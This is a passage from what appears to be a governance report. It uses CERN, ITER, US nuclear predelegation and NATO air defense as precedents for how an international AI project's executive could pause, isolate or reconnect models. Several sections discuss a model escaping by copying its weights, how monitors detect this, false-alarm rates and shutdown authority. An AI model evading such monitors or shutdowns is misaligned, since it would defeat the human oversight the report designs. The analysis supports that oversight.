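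That was probably a sensible compromise, and the people who made it understood the machine far better than the delegates did. But they were mostly risking CERN's own equipment. If an AI project restarted training after a serious incident with only half of its new safeguards in place, it could endanger the populations of every member state and many people elsewhere. The LHC repair is therefore a good precedent for letting an executive keep a system off, but a poor one for letting the executive decide when to turn a dangerous system back on.

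### The Council and Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status on the Council and a cooperation agreement with the laboratory. The Council needs a two-thirds majority of all members to grant observer status or approve cooperation with a state, so relations with Russia were clearly the Council's responsibility. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Director-General did not decide how CERN would respond.

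The Council met in an extraordinary closed session on 8 March, 12 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The resolution put before it suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with Russian institutions (CERN, 2022). All 23 members had already voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion, so disagreement about who was at fault explains little of the delay. NATO's ambassadors had acted on the day of the invasion, but they had plans ready and a far more urgent reason to act. According to the resolution, the management's own role was to comply with international sanctions.

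Further steps took longer and divided the members more. On 25 March, the Council adopted additional measures after what CERN's *Two Hundred and Seventh Session of the Council* (2022) calls "a series of votes". It asked the management to prepare information and an action plan for June, when it would consider suspending the cooperation agreements. In June it declared only that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when it expired. CERN (2023) announced the final decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion. Most of that time does not reflect how fast the Council works, because the members had chosen to let a five-year agreement run out.

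The Council also had an agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia. Meduza (2024), citing the news outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 members voted in June 2024 to end it. This was a majority, but the decision needed 16 votes. Swissinfo reports that many members abstained, and under this rule each abstention helped to keep the agreement in force. CERN (2024) records only that the Council decided not to terminate it.

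Members were divided over both LEP and this partnership, so each outcome depended on what would happen if they failed to agree. LEP stayed switched off, and the disputed partnership stayed in place. An AI project's founders would have to choose what happens in a deadlock for each kind of emergency decision. A deadlock is much safer if a model stays isolated until 16 members vote to reconnect it than if it goes back online unless 16 vote to keep it isolated.

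### Why ITER's Director-General had less power

The title of Director-General does not guarantee much authority. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has a council of members and a Director-General, as CERN does. But ITER's members supply most of the reactor's parts through domestic agencies that answer to their own governments, so the Director-General was responsible for a machine whose parts other people controlled. An outside management assessment in 2013 found the position too weak, and reforms in 2015 gave the Director-General more authority to make decisions for the project as a whole.

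CERN's Director-General has an easier task because CERN owns its accelerators and employs the people who run them. An AI project could resemble either organization. If it owned its data centers and employed the operators, its executive could order a shutdown and expect them to carry it out within minutes. If members or companies contributed computing power from their own sites, the executive might have to ask each of them to disconnect. In addition to a treaty granting the power to isolate a model, the project would then need operators at every site who were bound to obey the order, and preferably a technical means of cutting the connection from outside.

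### Which powers an AI project could copy

CERN's members let the Director-General make large operational decisions within a programme they have approved, and this arrangement has survived a serious accident and a bitter internal dispute. Pausing a training run, cutting a model's network access and interrupting the copying of its weights are also operational decisions. A director-general with CERN's powers could probably order them without special emergency powers.

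The wording of the programme would matter a great deal, though. If the council had approved a training run with a fixed schedule, a one-day pause would be ordinary management, as LEP's extra month was, but a six-month pause might count as changing the programme, which at CERN takes two-thirds of all members. The executive would then need votes to depart from the plan, as LEP's supporters did. The founders could avoid this by specifying in the programme which test results require a pause. Pausing would then be part of the plan, and anyone who wanted to continue would need the votes. Starting the next stage of development would still be a new programme, for which even CERN's Director-General needs the Council's approval.

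CERN provides no precedent for delegating decisions about coercion. Its Convention bars it from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so it has no secret comparable to a set of model weights. Members may also withhold information from CERN when they think sharing it would harm their security. The Director-General commands staff and signs contracts, but has never had to decide whether to sabotage stolen technology or retaliate against a state. When CERN's members wanted to penalize a government, they made the decision themselves, choosing to suspend its observer status and start no new collaborations with it.

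## How presidents authorized nuclear use in advance

From late 1959, a handful of American commanders held written authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions without asking the President. This practice of granting authority before an emergency, for use only if stated conditions are met, is called predelegation. The people who drafted the conditions had to describe a crisis that none of them had ever seen, and the founders of an AI project would have the same difficulty.

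### A command that one attack could silence

After destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, US forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August. President Harry Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), only the President has the legal authority to launch nuclear weapons today.

That rule kept the weapons under civilian control, but it also made the whole arsenal depend on one person. An attack on Washington might kill the President or cut communications with the bomber bases. An enemy who expected this could hope to strike first and avoid retaliation.

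The law provides successors to the President, but Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that succession would work fast enough, since one attack could kill several successors at once and few of them would know the war plans. If command passed automatically down the military ranks, several people might each think they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. With predelegation, the President writes the orders in advance and remains their legal source. Predelegation also cost almost nothing, whereas a communications network able to survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive. British prime ministers prepare for the same danger with handwritten letters, one kept in a safe on each missile submarine.

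Predelegation involves a tradeoff that Peter Feaver, a political scientist, describes as the "always/never dilemma". Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Many measures that help with one make the other harder. Leaders also want much tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation favors "always" over both "never" and civilian control, and that it is tolerable only if commanders keep strictly to the terms of the delegation.

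### The instructions of 1959

In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal approaches. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, which added attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, sets out this history. The broader authorization had no effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them, which took about two and a half years, until late 1959.

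The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation if nobody could reach the President or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that got the instructions released.

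The authority did not cover minor clashes. The drafters defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat to the security of the United States or to major US forces. The attack did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have replied with nuclear ones, as Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

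Under the order to Strategic Air Command, which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a commander could retaliate for an attack on the United States only after confirming, through procedures the President had approved, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". It also had to be impossible to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers.

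The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible (State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). The public part of this order therefore treats silence from Washington as evidence of an attack, which was dangerous if anything other than a nuclear war could cut every line.

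The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the President again. Until then, he could use it only in "circumstances of grave necessity", and he had to respect any agreement with the country whose territory he was using. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might turn them back before they reached their targets. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the President.

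By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had approved an updated version of Eisenhower's advance authorization, which he understood to be basically unchanged. The clearest short account dates from that month, when his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized the authorization as four situations (Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

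| Event | What the commander could attack | Duty to contact the President |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Nuclear attack on the US | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
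| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

A commander had the most freedom to use weapons that would explode in the upper atmosphere or over the open sea, but he had to try everything to reach the President before using weapons that would destroy cities. Bundy traced the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces.

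Large parts of the instructions are still secret. Censors withheld three full pages of the order to Strategic Air Command and most of its section on limits, including everything after the words "grave necessity". They removed five consecutive pages from the Atlantic order and even the subject line from the European one (the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*). According to Burr, the Defense Department apparently objected to full release of the general instructions because some passages related to war plans still in effect. Historians know that a commander had to authenticate an attack, but because of these cuts they don't know exactly how. The archive's copies of the three orders are also incomplete, and later versions may have replaced them.

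### How the authority spread

Eisenhower worried that no text could cover every case. At a meeting in December 1958, he asked what a commander should do if a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, and whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Officials assured him that the draft set out only principles and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases (State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*).

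Lay had found similar problems in an earlier draft. The draft gave a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an example of an attack, although the definition required a major assault. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked whether the attacker might come from a Middle Eastern country. It also allowed a defending commander to hit attacking forces inside Soviet-bloc territory. Lay warned that this might amount to retaliation if the commander used long-range weapons.

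Eisenhower had more trouble controlling who held the authority. The 1957 authorization allowed it to be delegated, where necessary, only as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. In June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". By December, according to the National Security Archive, he wanted his specific approval to be required before anyone passed it to a lower level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe.

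Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, reportedly passed this authority down anyway. The account comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg wrote that Felt had authorized subordinates to act if they lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii, because radio links across the Pacific often failed. Eisenhower feared that an attack would cut him off from his admirals, and Felt applied the same reasoning to his own fleets. If the recipients commanded numbered fleets, their rank was one the 1957 text allowed, but Felt skipped the approval that Eisenhower had since demanded.

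At a news conference in 1977, Ellsberg described a case much further down the chain of command. In 1960 a major at Kunsan, in South Korea, had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China (Papers Past's *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*). This is one man's recollection of an interview. The major may have had no authority at all, but his belief that he did could have been just as dangerous.

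Secrecy made such errors harder to catch. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. An officer in Korea could not check what he had heard against the text, and it was hard for the White House to find out what he had heard.

Not every general accepted the limits. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The public parts of the 1959 instructions allow a strike before the enemy has attacked only against an imminent missile launch from the sea.

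### A flaw that survived the reviews

John F. Kennedy learned of the instructions on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration, when Eisenhower and an aide showed him the book containing them (Burr 2020, in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Within two weeks, Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

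In January 1963 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He thought that only the President should decide to launch. But the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve the updated instructions authorizing nuclear use in advance. He probably still saw the danger, but nobody had found another cheap way to guarantee retaliation if the President was dead.

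Johnson's review in March 1964 also left the line of succession unclear. According to his military aide's notes, authority would pass to the Vice President and, if there was none, to McNamara. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

Until October 1968, the orders had a more serious flaw. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, explained to Johnson at a meeting that they called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union" and China if the President was dead or missing during an attack. *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) records three recommended changes. Commanders could direct a limited response at either the Soviet Union or China instead of striking both. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the instructions and a summary of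 American nuclear agreements with other countries. The Joint Chiefs agreed, as did Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, who told Johnson, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

These orders seem inconsistent with Bundy's 1964 summary. Bundy named only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, and wrote that an attack on US forces abroad did not permit a strike on Soviet territory. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, cannot say which war plan contained the automatic response or why nobody had removed it earlier. Bundy may have left out a detail, or the predelegation instructions may have triggered a separate plan that he did not describe. Either way, a president who relied on the summary would not have known what his commanders would do. A council that approved a short description of its executive's emergency powers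 could make the same mistake, especially if the details were in a technical annex that few delegates read.

The later history is mostly secret. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the authority, but the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found indications that it lasted at least until the late 1980s. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2017 email in which the command now responsible for nuclear forces based the authority to release weapons on the laws of presidential succession. It is unclear from the email whether any predelegation survives.

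### Locks that need a code

A written limit does not physically prevent an officer with a working nuclear weapon from using it. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

The first concern was the security of weapons in Europe. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* recounts that a review during the 1961 Berlin crisis found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces. A presidential memorandum of June 1962 dealt with locks for NATO weapons. By March 1963 the lock project had the highest national priority, and that August officials were considering locks for Minuteman, a missile based in the United States (The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*).

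The locks conflict with predelegation, because a commander authorized to act when all contact with Washington is lost must already hold the codes. Feaver and Geers add that he must be able to issue an order that everyone below him will accept as genuine, so he could make an unauthorized order look authorized. A lock whose code was held in Hawaii would have stopped the major at Kunsan, but not an admiral in Hawaii who knew the code.

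Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, separates the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability at some point, some in peacetime, some early in a conflict and some later. A government can keep the codes until a crisis begins and then send them out, but it risks waiting too long.

### Soviet orders in Cuba

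The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1962, when it secretly sent nuclear weapons to Cuba. The shipment included missiles that could reach American cities, as well as warheads for short-range rockets that Soviet troops could have fired at an invading army. The commander, General Issa Pliyev, was thousands of miles from Moscow, and an invasion would probably have disrupted his communications.

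In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that before Pliyev left, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given him permission to use the short-range weapons against an invasion if he could not reach Moscow. Staff officers drafted a written order granting this permission in September, but the defense minister did not sign it. Historians still disagree about how firm the spoken permission was.

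When the crisis began, Moscow took back the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 22 October it told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October it forbade him to use them without its approval. Moscow could do this because its radio link to Pliyev worked. The warheads apparently had no coded locks, so if the link had failed during an invasion, only the obedience of Pliyev and his officers would have prevented their use.

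That same day two of Pliyev's subordinates tried to reach him about an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When they couldn't, they ordered their crews to shoot it down with a conventional missile, which killed the pilot. Moscow had not authorized this. Khrushchev had kept control of the nuclear warheads, but officers two levels below him still made a decision that could have started the war.

### What the allies knew

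Predelegation directly concerned America's European allies because a nuclear war in Europe would have been fought on their territory. The same American general commanded U.S. forces in Europe and served as SACEUR, NATO's top commander. During the Cuban missile crisis, that general was Lauris Norstad. According to Feaver and Geers, he had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

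Five months earlier, in May 1962, NATO's ministers had agreed in Athens on guidelines for when members would consult each other. The United States and the United Kingdom promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed, but the allies had no veto. If the Soviet Union made an unmistakable nuclear attack, NATO would respond in kind, with very little chance of consultation. If it made a full-scale conventional attack, the ministers expected to have time to consult. If conventional forces could not hold off a smaller attack, the North Atlantic Council would discuss the matter before anyone used nuclear weapons.

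The Athens guidelines and Eisenhower's instructions both relaxed the duty to ask first when a decision was urgent. But for a full-scale conventional attack in Europe, the ministers expected to have time for consultation, while the secret American instructions allowed a commander who could not reach the President to use nuclear weapons on his own. Such a commander would have had even less chance of consulting the allies.

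American officials had foreseen the conflict. In June 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower agreed that commanders must not break agreements with their host countries, but he relied on secrecy to keep allies from reacting as Dulles feared. Lay noticed that the new draft weakened one clause, which had required the consent of the country concerned and now required only respect for applicable agreements, "if any". A country without such an agreement was not told that its consent was no longer required.

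The secrecy also excluded the public and most of Congress. In early 1960 Eisenhower's advisers discussed how to stop a congressional committee from pursuing advance authorization. Eisenhower suggested saying only that he had taken the measures he thought necessary for extremely critical situations (Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*). In September 1964, after his election opponent Barry Goldwater had raised the subject, Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception" and advised a correction, but Johnson never made one.

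### Where an AI project differs

In an AI project, the power would come from a council, whose members would presumably have to read the terms before granting it. Unlike Dulles's allies, who never saw the instructions, they could object, and they would probably demand narrower terms. They might also take longer to agree. Eisenhower's officials answered to one president and still needed two and a half years to turn his authorization into orders. If takeoff lasted a year or two, founders who left the details until later could still be drafting them when it ended.

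A council also makes it harder to define when the executive may act alone. A commander could usually tell whether he had reached the President, but an executive might reach only 25 of 32 governments, or reach all of them and find them split. Eisenhower's conditions covered an absent president and did not address what to do if the president was undecided. The founders would need separate rules for losing contact with members and for members failing to agree, because if they wrote only that the executive could act when the council "cannot decide in time", every disagreement might qualify.

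Recognizing the event would be harder too. A nuclear explosion is difficult to miss, and for most of the Cold War the attacker's identity was a secondary concern, since a ballistic missile shows where it came from. McNamara still worried about a mistake. An unusual transfer of data from an AI project might be a theft, a model copying itself or an engineer making a backup. Suppose a real escape happens on one day in 1,000, and a monitor catches every escape but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days it would raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. (The figures are illustrative.)

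Ten false alarms are tolerable if the executive responds to each by disconnecting a model for an hour, because the project loses only ten hours in nearly three years. If the response is to sabotage a suspected thief, even one false alarm could start a conflict. Feaver and Geers take a similar view of cyberattacks, where the attacker often isn't known for some time. They think predelegation suits defensive steps, such as blocking malicious traffic, but that the attacker must be firmly identified before any significant retaliation. They also expect part of the defense to be automatic, as it was at the LHC. NATO's missile-defense rules are therefore a closer match than the orders to bomb the Soviet Union, because they also cover a defensive act that must be decided within minutes.

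The always/never dilemma is milder for an order to stop a model than for an order to launch a nuclear weapon, because an unauthorized shutdown usually wastes only some computing time. It can do more harm if hospitals or power grids depend on the model, or if an attacker learns to trigger shutdowns on purpose.

Coded locks make more sense for restarting or reconnecting a dangerous model, which seldom has to be done within minutes, than for an emergency stop, which should not require a code from a member government. Several members could hold shared keys to the locks.

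## What NATO delegates to its commander and Secretary General

NATO's members agree in advance on the rules for stopping a ballistic missile. SACEUR, who commands NATO's operations, and the officers below him then apply those rules without asking the Council again. This lets NATO stop a missile that could land within minutes, whereas the Council needed several hours in February 2022 to activate defense plans that were already written.

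Members must consent in two ways. They jointly approve each mission in the Council, along with its rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. This takes unanimity, and the rules stay secret to keep opponents guessing, according to Jozwiak's *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes, Can It Shoot Them* (2025). Each government separately decides what to contribute, because NATO has few forces of its own. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, reports that most forces remain under national command until their governments transfer them. A government can attach caveats to the transfer, such as requiring its officers to get permission from home before joining a new operation. The Council may therefore have authorized a response that a particular aircraft is not free to carry out.

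### Ten minutes on 4 March 2026

During Iran's war with the United States and Israel, an Iranian missile flew toward Türkiye, a NATO member. *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026), a statement from SACEUR's headquarters, SHAPE, gives the fullest official account. In less than ten minutes, NATO personnel identified the missile, confirmed its trajectory, alerted defenses on land and at sea, and launched an interceptor. A fragment landed in the Turkish province of Hatay and hurt nobody, according to the news site DroneXL (2026). Iran denied aiming at Türkiye.

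The same day, the head of Air Command, NATO's air headquarters at Ramstein in Germany, raised the readiness of missile defenses across the alliance. The commander recommended keeping it there until the threat from Iran subsided, and SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, agreed. On 5 March the members' ambassadors discussed the change and gave it "strong and unanimous support". SHAPE gave the sequence of these events but not their times, so the launch is the only step with a known duration.

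| Step | Who acted | When | The Council's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the missile and launch an interceptor | Missile-defense crews | 4 March, in under 10 minutes | Members had agreed to the mission beforehand |
| Raise readiness across the alliance | Head of Air Command | 4 March | Discussed and supported it on 5 March |
| Keep readiness high until the threat subsides | Head of Air Command proposed it and SACEUR agreed | By 5 March | Discussed and supported it on 5 March |
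| Treat the missile as an attack on all members | Nobody | Not done | Members kept this decision |

The crews launched on authority that the members had granted long before. Under a policy that defense ministers endorsed in February 2025, members assign NATO, "on a permanent basis", their authority to defend one another from air and missile attack, in peacetime as well as in war (NATO, 2025). Senior commanders set the direction and allocate resources, and lower-level units have latitude to respond as events require.

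The basis for the higher alert is less clear. The head of Air Command acted before the ambassadors met. After their meeting, NATO (2026) wrote that SACEUR would continue to adjust the alliance's force posture "whenever needed", so the commanders apparently had this power already. In that case, the ambassadors gave political backing to an alert that did not depend on it. The alert also had no end date and would last until somebody judged that the threat had subsided, so a government that wanted to end it would have had to raise the matter itself.

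No military officer decided how NATO would respond to Iran. Secretary General Mark Rutte said on 5 March that the alliance did not plan to invoke Article 5, its mutual defense clause, as Meijer and Gray reported for Reuters. NATO's 2025 policy counts offensive operations, which could include destroying missiles before launch, as part of air and missile defense in the broad sense. But it does not authorize SACEUR to order such strikes alone, and none followed.

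The ten-minute figure comes from SHAPE's own spokesman, who was praising his colleagues when he gave it. But Türkiye's defense ministry counted three more interceptions that month, on the 9th, 13th and 30th, according to DroneXL. Together, the interceptions are good evidence that a 32-member alliance can respond within minutes to a missile on a known course, but weaker evidence of how quickly it can respond to threats that officers must first interpret.

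### Who may fire over the Baltic

Intruding aircraft are usually harder to interpret than missiles, and for two decades the members delegated much less authority to deal with them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets of their own, so other members have taken turns guarding their airspace since 2004. Until this year their job was air policing, a peacetime task of identifying intruders and escorting them away. Air Command's chief of staff explained around 2015, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Providing a Clear Message*, that policing jets could not engage an aircraft unless they first went back under national command.

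By 2025, who could authorize a NATO pilot to fire depended on which country the jet belonged to. Jozwiak gives the hypothetical case of Italian planes that NATO asks to shoot down drones over Poland. Someone in Rome would have to approve, who might be a military chief, the defense minister or even the prime minister. Other governments let SACEUR or his commanders decide. Tidey (2025), in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*, explains that countries also require different evidence. One may let its pilots fire on a radar reading, while another requires them to see the target first.

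The Baltic mission did not fire a shot in its first 22 years. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia, about 14 minutes after it crossed the border, according to times reported by the German broadcaster DW. It is not clear who gave permission to fire. AP's *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026) quotes Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur: "we decided that we need to take it down". According to the Romanian Defence Ministry's *A first for the “Carpathian Vipers” Detachment*, NATO's air operations center at Uedem, Germany, sent up the jets, and the pilots went through an approval procedure before firing. On 8 June a French jet shot down another drone over Latvia. Latvia's defense minister said that NATO command had made the final decision in that case, Reuters (2026) reported.

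A month later, at a summit in Ankara, NATO's leaders agreed to turn the policing mission into an air defense mission. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) describes the change as part of an update to NATO's whole air and missile defense plan. Grynkewich had told the US Senate in March that the plan was being rewritten for the first time in decades (DefenseScoop, *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades*, 2026). The new mission began on 1 August (Estonian Defence Ministry, *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo*, 2026). The jets now belong to the same system as NATO's ground-based missiles and radars. SACEUR is responsible for the conduct of air defense, and Air Command oversees it around the clock from Uedem and two other centers (NATO, 2026).

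None of these official texts specifies who may order a pilot to fire. Pevkur came closest when he said that the main difference was the authority given to SACEUR and the pilots, but he declined to go into details, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* (2026), published by a defense news service, traces the authority from SACEUR through Uedem to the cockpit. It also quotes Pevkur as saying that once a pilot has identified a threat and checked the risk to people below, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". The exception is a pilot whose government has attached a caveat.

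| | Air policing, until 31 July 2026 | Air defense, from 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Identify intruders and escort them away | The same, plus defense against drones, aircraft and missiles |
| Who sends up the jets | Uedem | Uedem |
| Who permits a pilot to fire | The jet's home government, or a NATO commander if that government had agreed | SACEUR, through Uedem and down to the pilot |
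| Political consultation before shooting down a drone | Often | No longer necessary |
| National caveats | Allowed | Still allowed |

*The rows on permission and consultation rest on ministers' remarks and press reports, because the rules themselves are secret.*

The summit seems to have changed the default more than the outer limits of SACEUR's authority. SACEUR now decides unless a government has written a caveat in advance to keep the decision for itself, whereas governments previously had to give SACEUR that authority explicitly. The change matters most at night, when nobody in the capital is awake to decide. Großwald points out that if a pilot over Vilnius shoots at the wrong aircraft, NATO's military command is now responsible, rather than a national government.

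It is hard to tell so far whether the new mission responds faster. On 15 September Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania about 20 minutes after the military had detected it, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026). That is six minutes longer than in the Estonian case in May, under the old rules. But Estonia's military had been tracking the drone before it crossed the border, and a jet was already in the air. Neither figure shows how much of the time was spent asking for permission.

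Caveats will probably survive. NATO's leaders discussed reducing them in 2006, when the caveats were hampering operations in Afghanistan, but achieved little. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that it was "far-fetched" to expect them to disappear soon, because they concern citizens "either dying or killing in the name of NATO". An AI project would face a similar problem if members supplied computing power from their own sites, as ITER's members supply parts. Even if the council authorized its executive to isolate a model anywhere, a member could still reserve the right to approve any shutdown on its own territory.

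### Alerting troops and sending them

NATO has delegated authority over ground forces in smaller steps. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the alliance set up a task force of up to 5,000 troops that could start moving within days. In 2015 the members gave SACEUR, then General Philip Breedlove, the power to alert the force, mobilize it and take it to the airfield. Stars and Stripes reported that the troops still needed the Council's approval to take off.

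This saved time because soldiers could mobilize while the Council deliberated. If, for example, mobilizing takes two days and the Council takes three, the whole process takes five days in sequence but only three if both happen at once. The saving equals the shorter of the two times, so it is close to nothing when either step is very quick. Stars and Stripes put the possible gain at a couple of days for a force that normally needed about five.

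Jonathan Eyal, a NATO expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thought Breedlove's powers would be meaningless unless the Council also learned to decide faster. That is too harsh, because a force already waiting at the airfield arrives sooner once the Council agrees, but he was right that the powers don't help when the Council cannot agree. Breedlove himself said that a very high readiness force needed "a very high readiness decision-making system".

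Letting the executive prepare while the council debates would help an AI project little in its most urgent cases, because cutting a connection needs almost no preparation. It would help more if hospitals depended on the model. The executive could move them to a backup system during the debate, and the council could then order a shutdown without interrupting patients' care.

SACEUR's powers to move forces have grown since 2015. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that the defense plans activated in February 2022 give SACEUR "broad authorities", and cited the shooting down of drones over Poland in September 2025 as an example. Two days after that incident, NATO began Eastern Sentry, which moved extra jets and air defenses to its eastern border. According to NATO, Rutte said that he and Grynkewich had launched it. Before the Ankara summit, Grynkewich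 also sought freedom to move air defense units between countries and set their alert levels without formal approval from each member government. DroneXL, citing Politico, reported that members expected to agree. The finished plan is secret, so outsiders can't check how much of his request members accepted.

### The three-person Emergency Council

*NATO Needs an Emergency Council for Timely Crisis Management*, an Atlantic Council paper written by Daniel Bennett and Huseyn Panahov around 2015, proposed delegating the deployment decision that Breedlove had not been given the power to make. A three-member Emergency Council would decide whether to deploy at least part of the new task force. Its members would be the Secretary General, SACEUR and a representative of the country leading the force that year. The full Council would review the deployment as soon as possible and decide how long the troops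 stayed, and it could recall them. Bennett and Panahov expected troops to set out within hours instead of days.

They worried about an attacker who creates confusion on purpose. Eyal described the same danger, a threat "big enough to be seen as serious" but too small to unite the members. Russia had used soldiers without national uniforms in Ukraine in 2014. Such soldiers could dig in while the Council spent a week arguing about who they were. A small force that arrived early might deter them, and it would move only within NATO territory. Eyal would have gone further and let SACEUR order such a deployment alone.

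The politics of 2015 may explain why NATO never created the Emergency Council. Germany was a main contributor to the alliance's crisis forces and was wary of escalating tensions with Russia. German media reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel was uneasy even about an American decision to store some 250 armored vehicles in eastern member states. Her government would hardly have let three people send German soldiers toward the Russian border. In most years Germany would not have held one of the three seats. Two would belong to NATO officials, one of them SACEUR, who is always an American general.

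The power to recall troops is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Once troops have arrived, the other side may have reacted to them, and withdrawing them may look like a retreat. The proposal does not specify how the full Council would vote on a recall. Under NATO's usual consensus rule, any member could block it, including the country that had asked for the troops and the lead country that had helped to send them. Ending a deployment that three people had approved might therefore require all 28 governments to agree. The drafters could have avoided this by making each deployment lapse after a few days unless the Council renewed it.

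The proposal also leaves out the voting rule for the three. If they had to be unanimous, the lead country could veto the deployment of its own soldiers. With a majority rule, the Secretary General and SACEUR could send a country's troops over its objection, which no member has ever accepted. Unanimity would be the only realistic rule, and it would still be much faster than getting agreement from 28 capitals.

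### Solana and the air strikes of 1999

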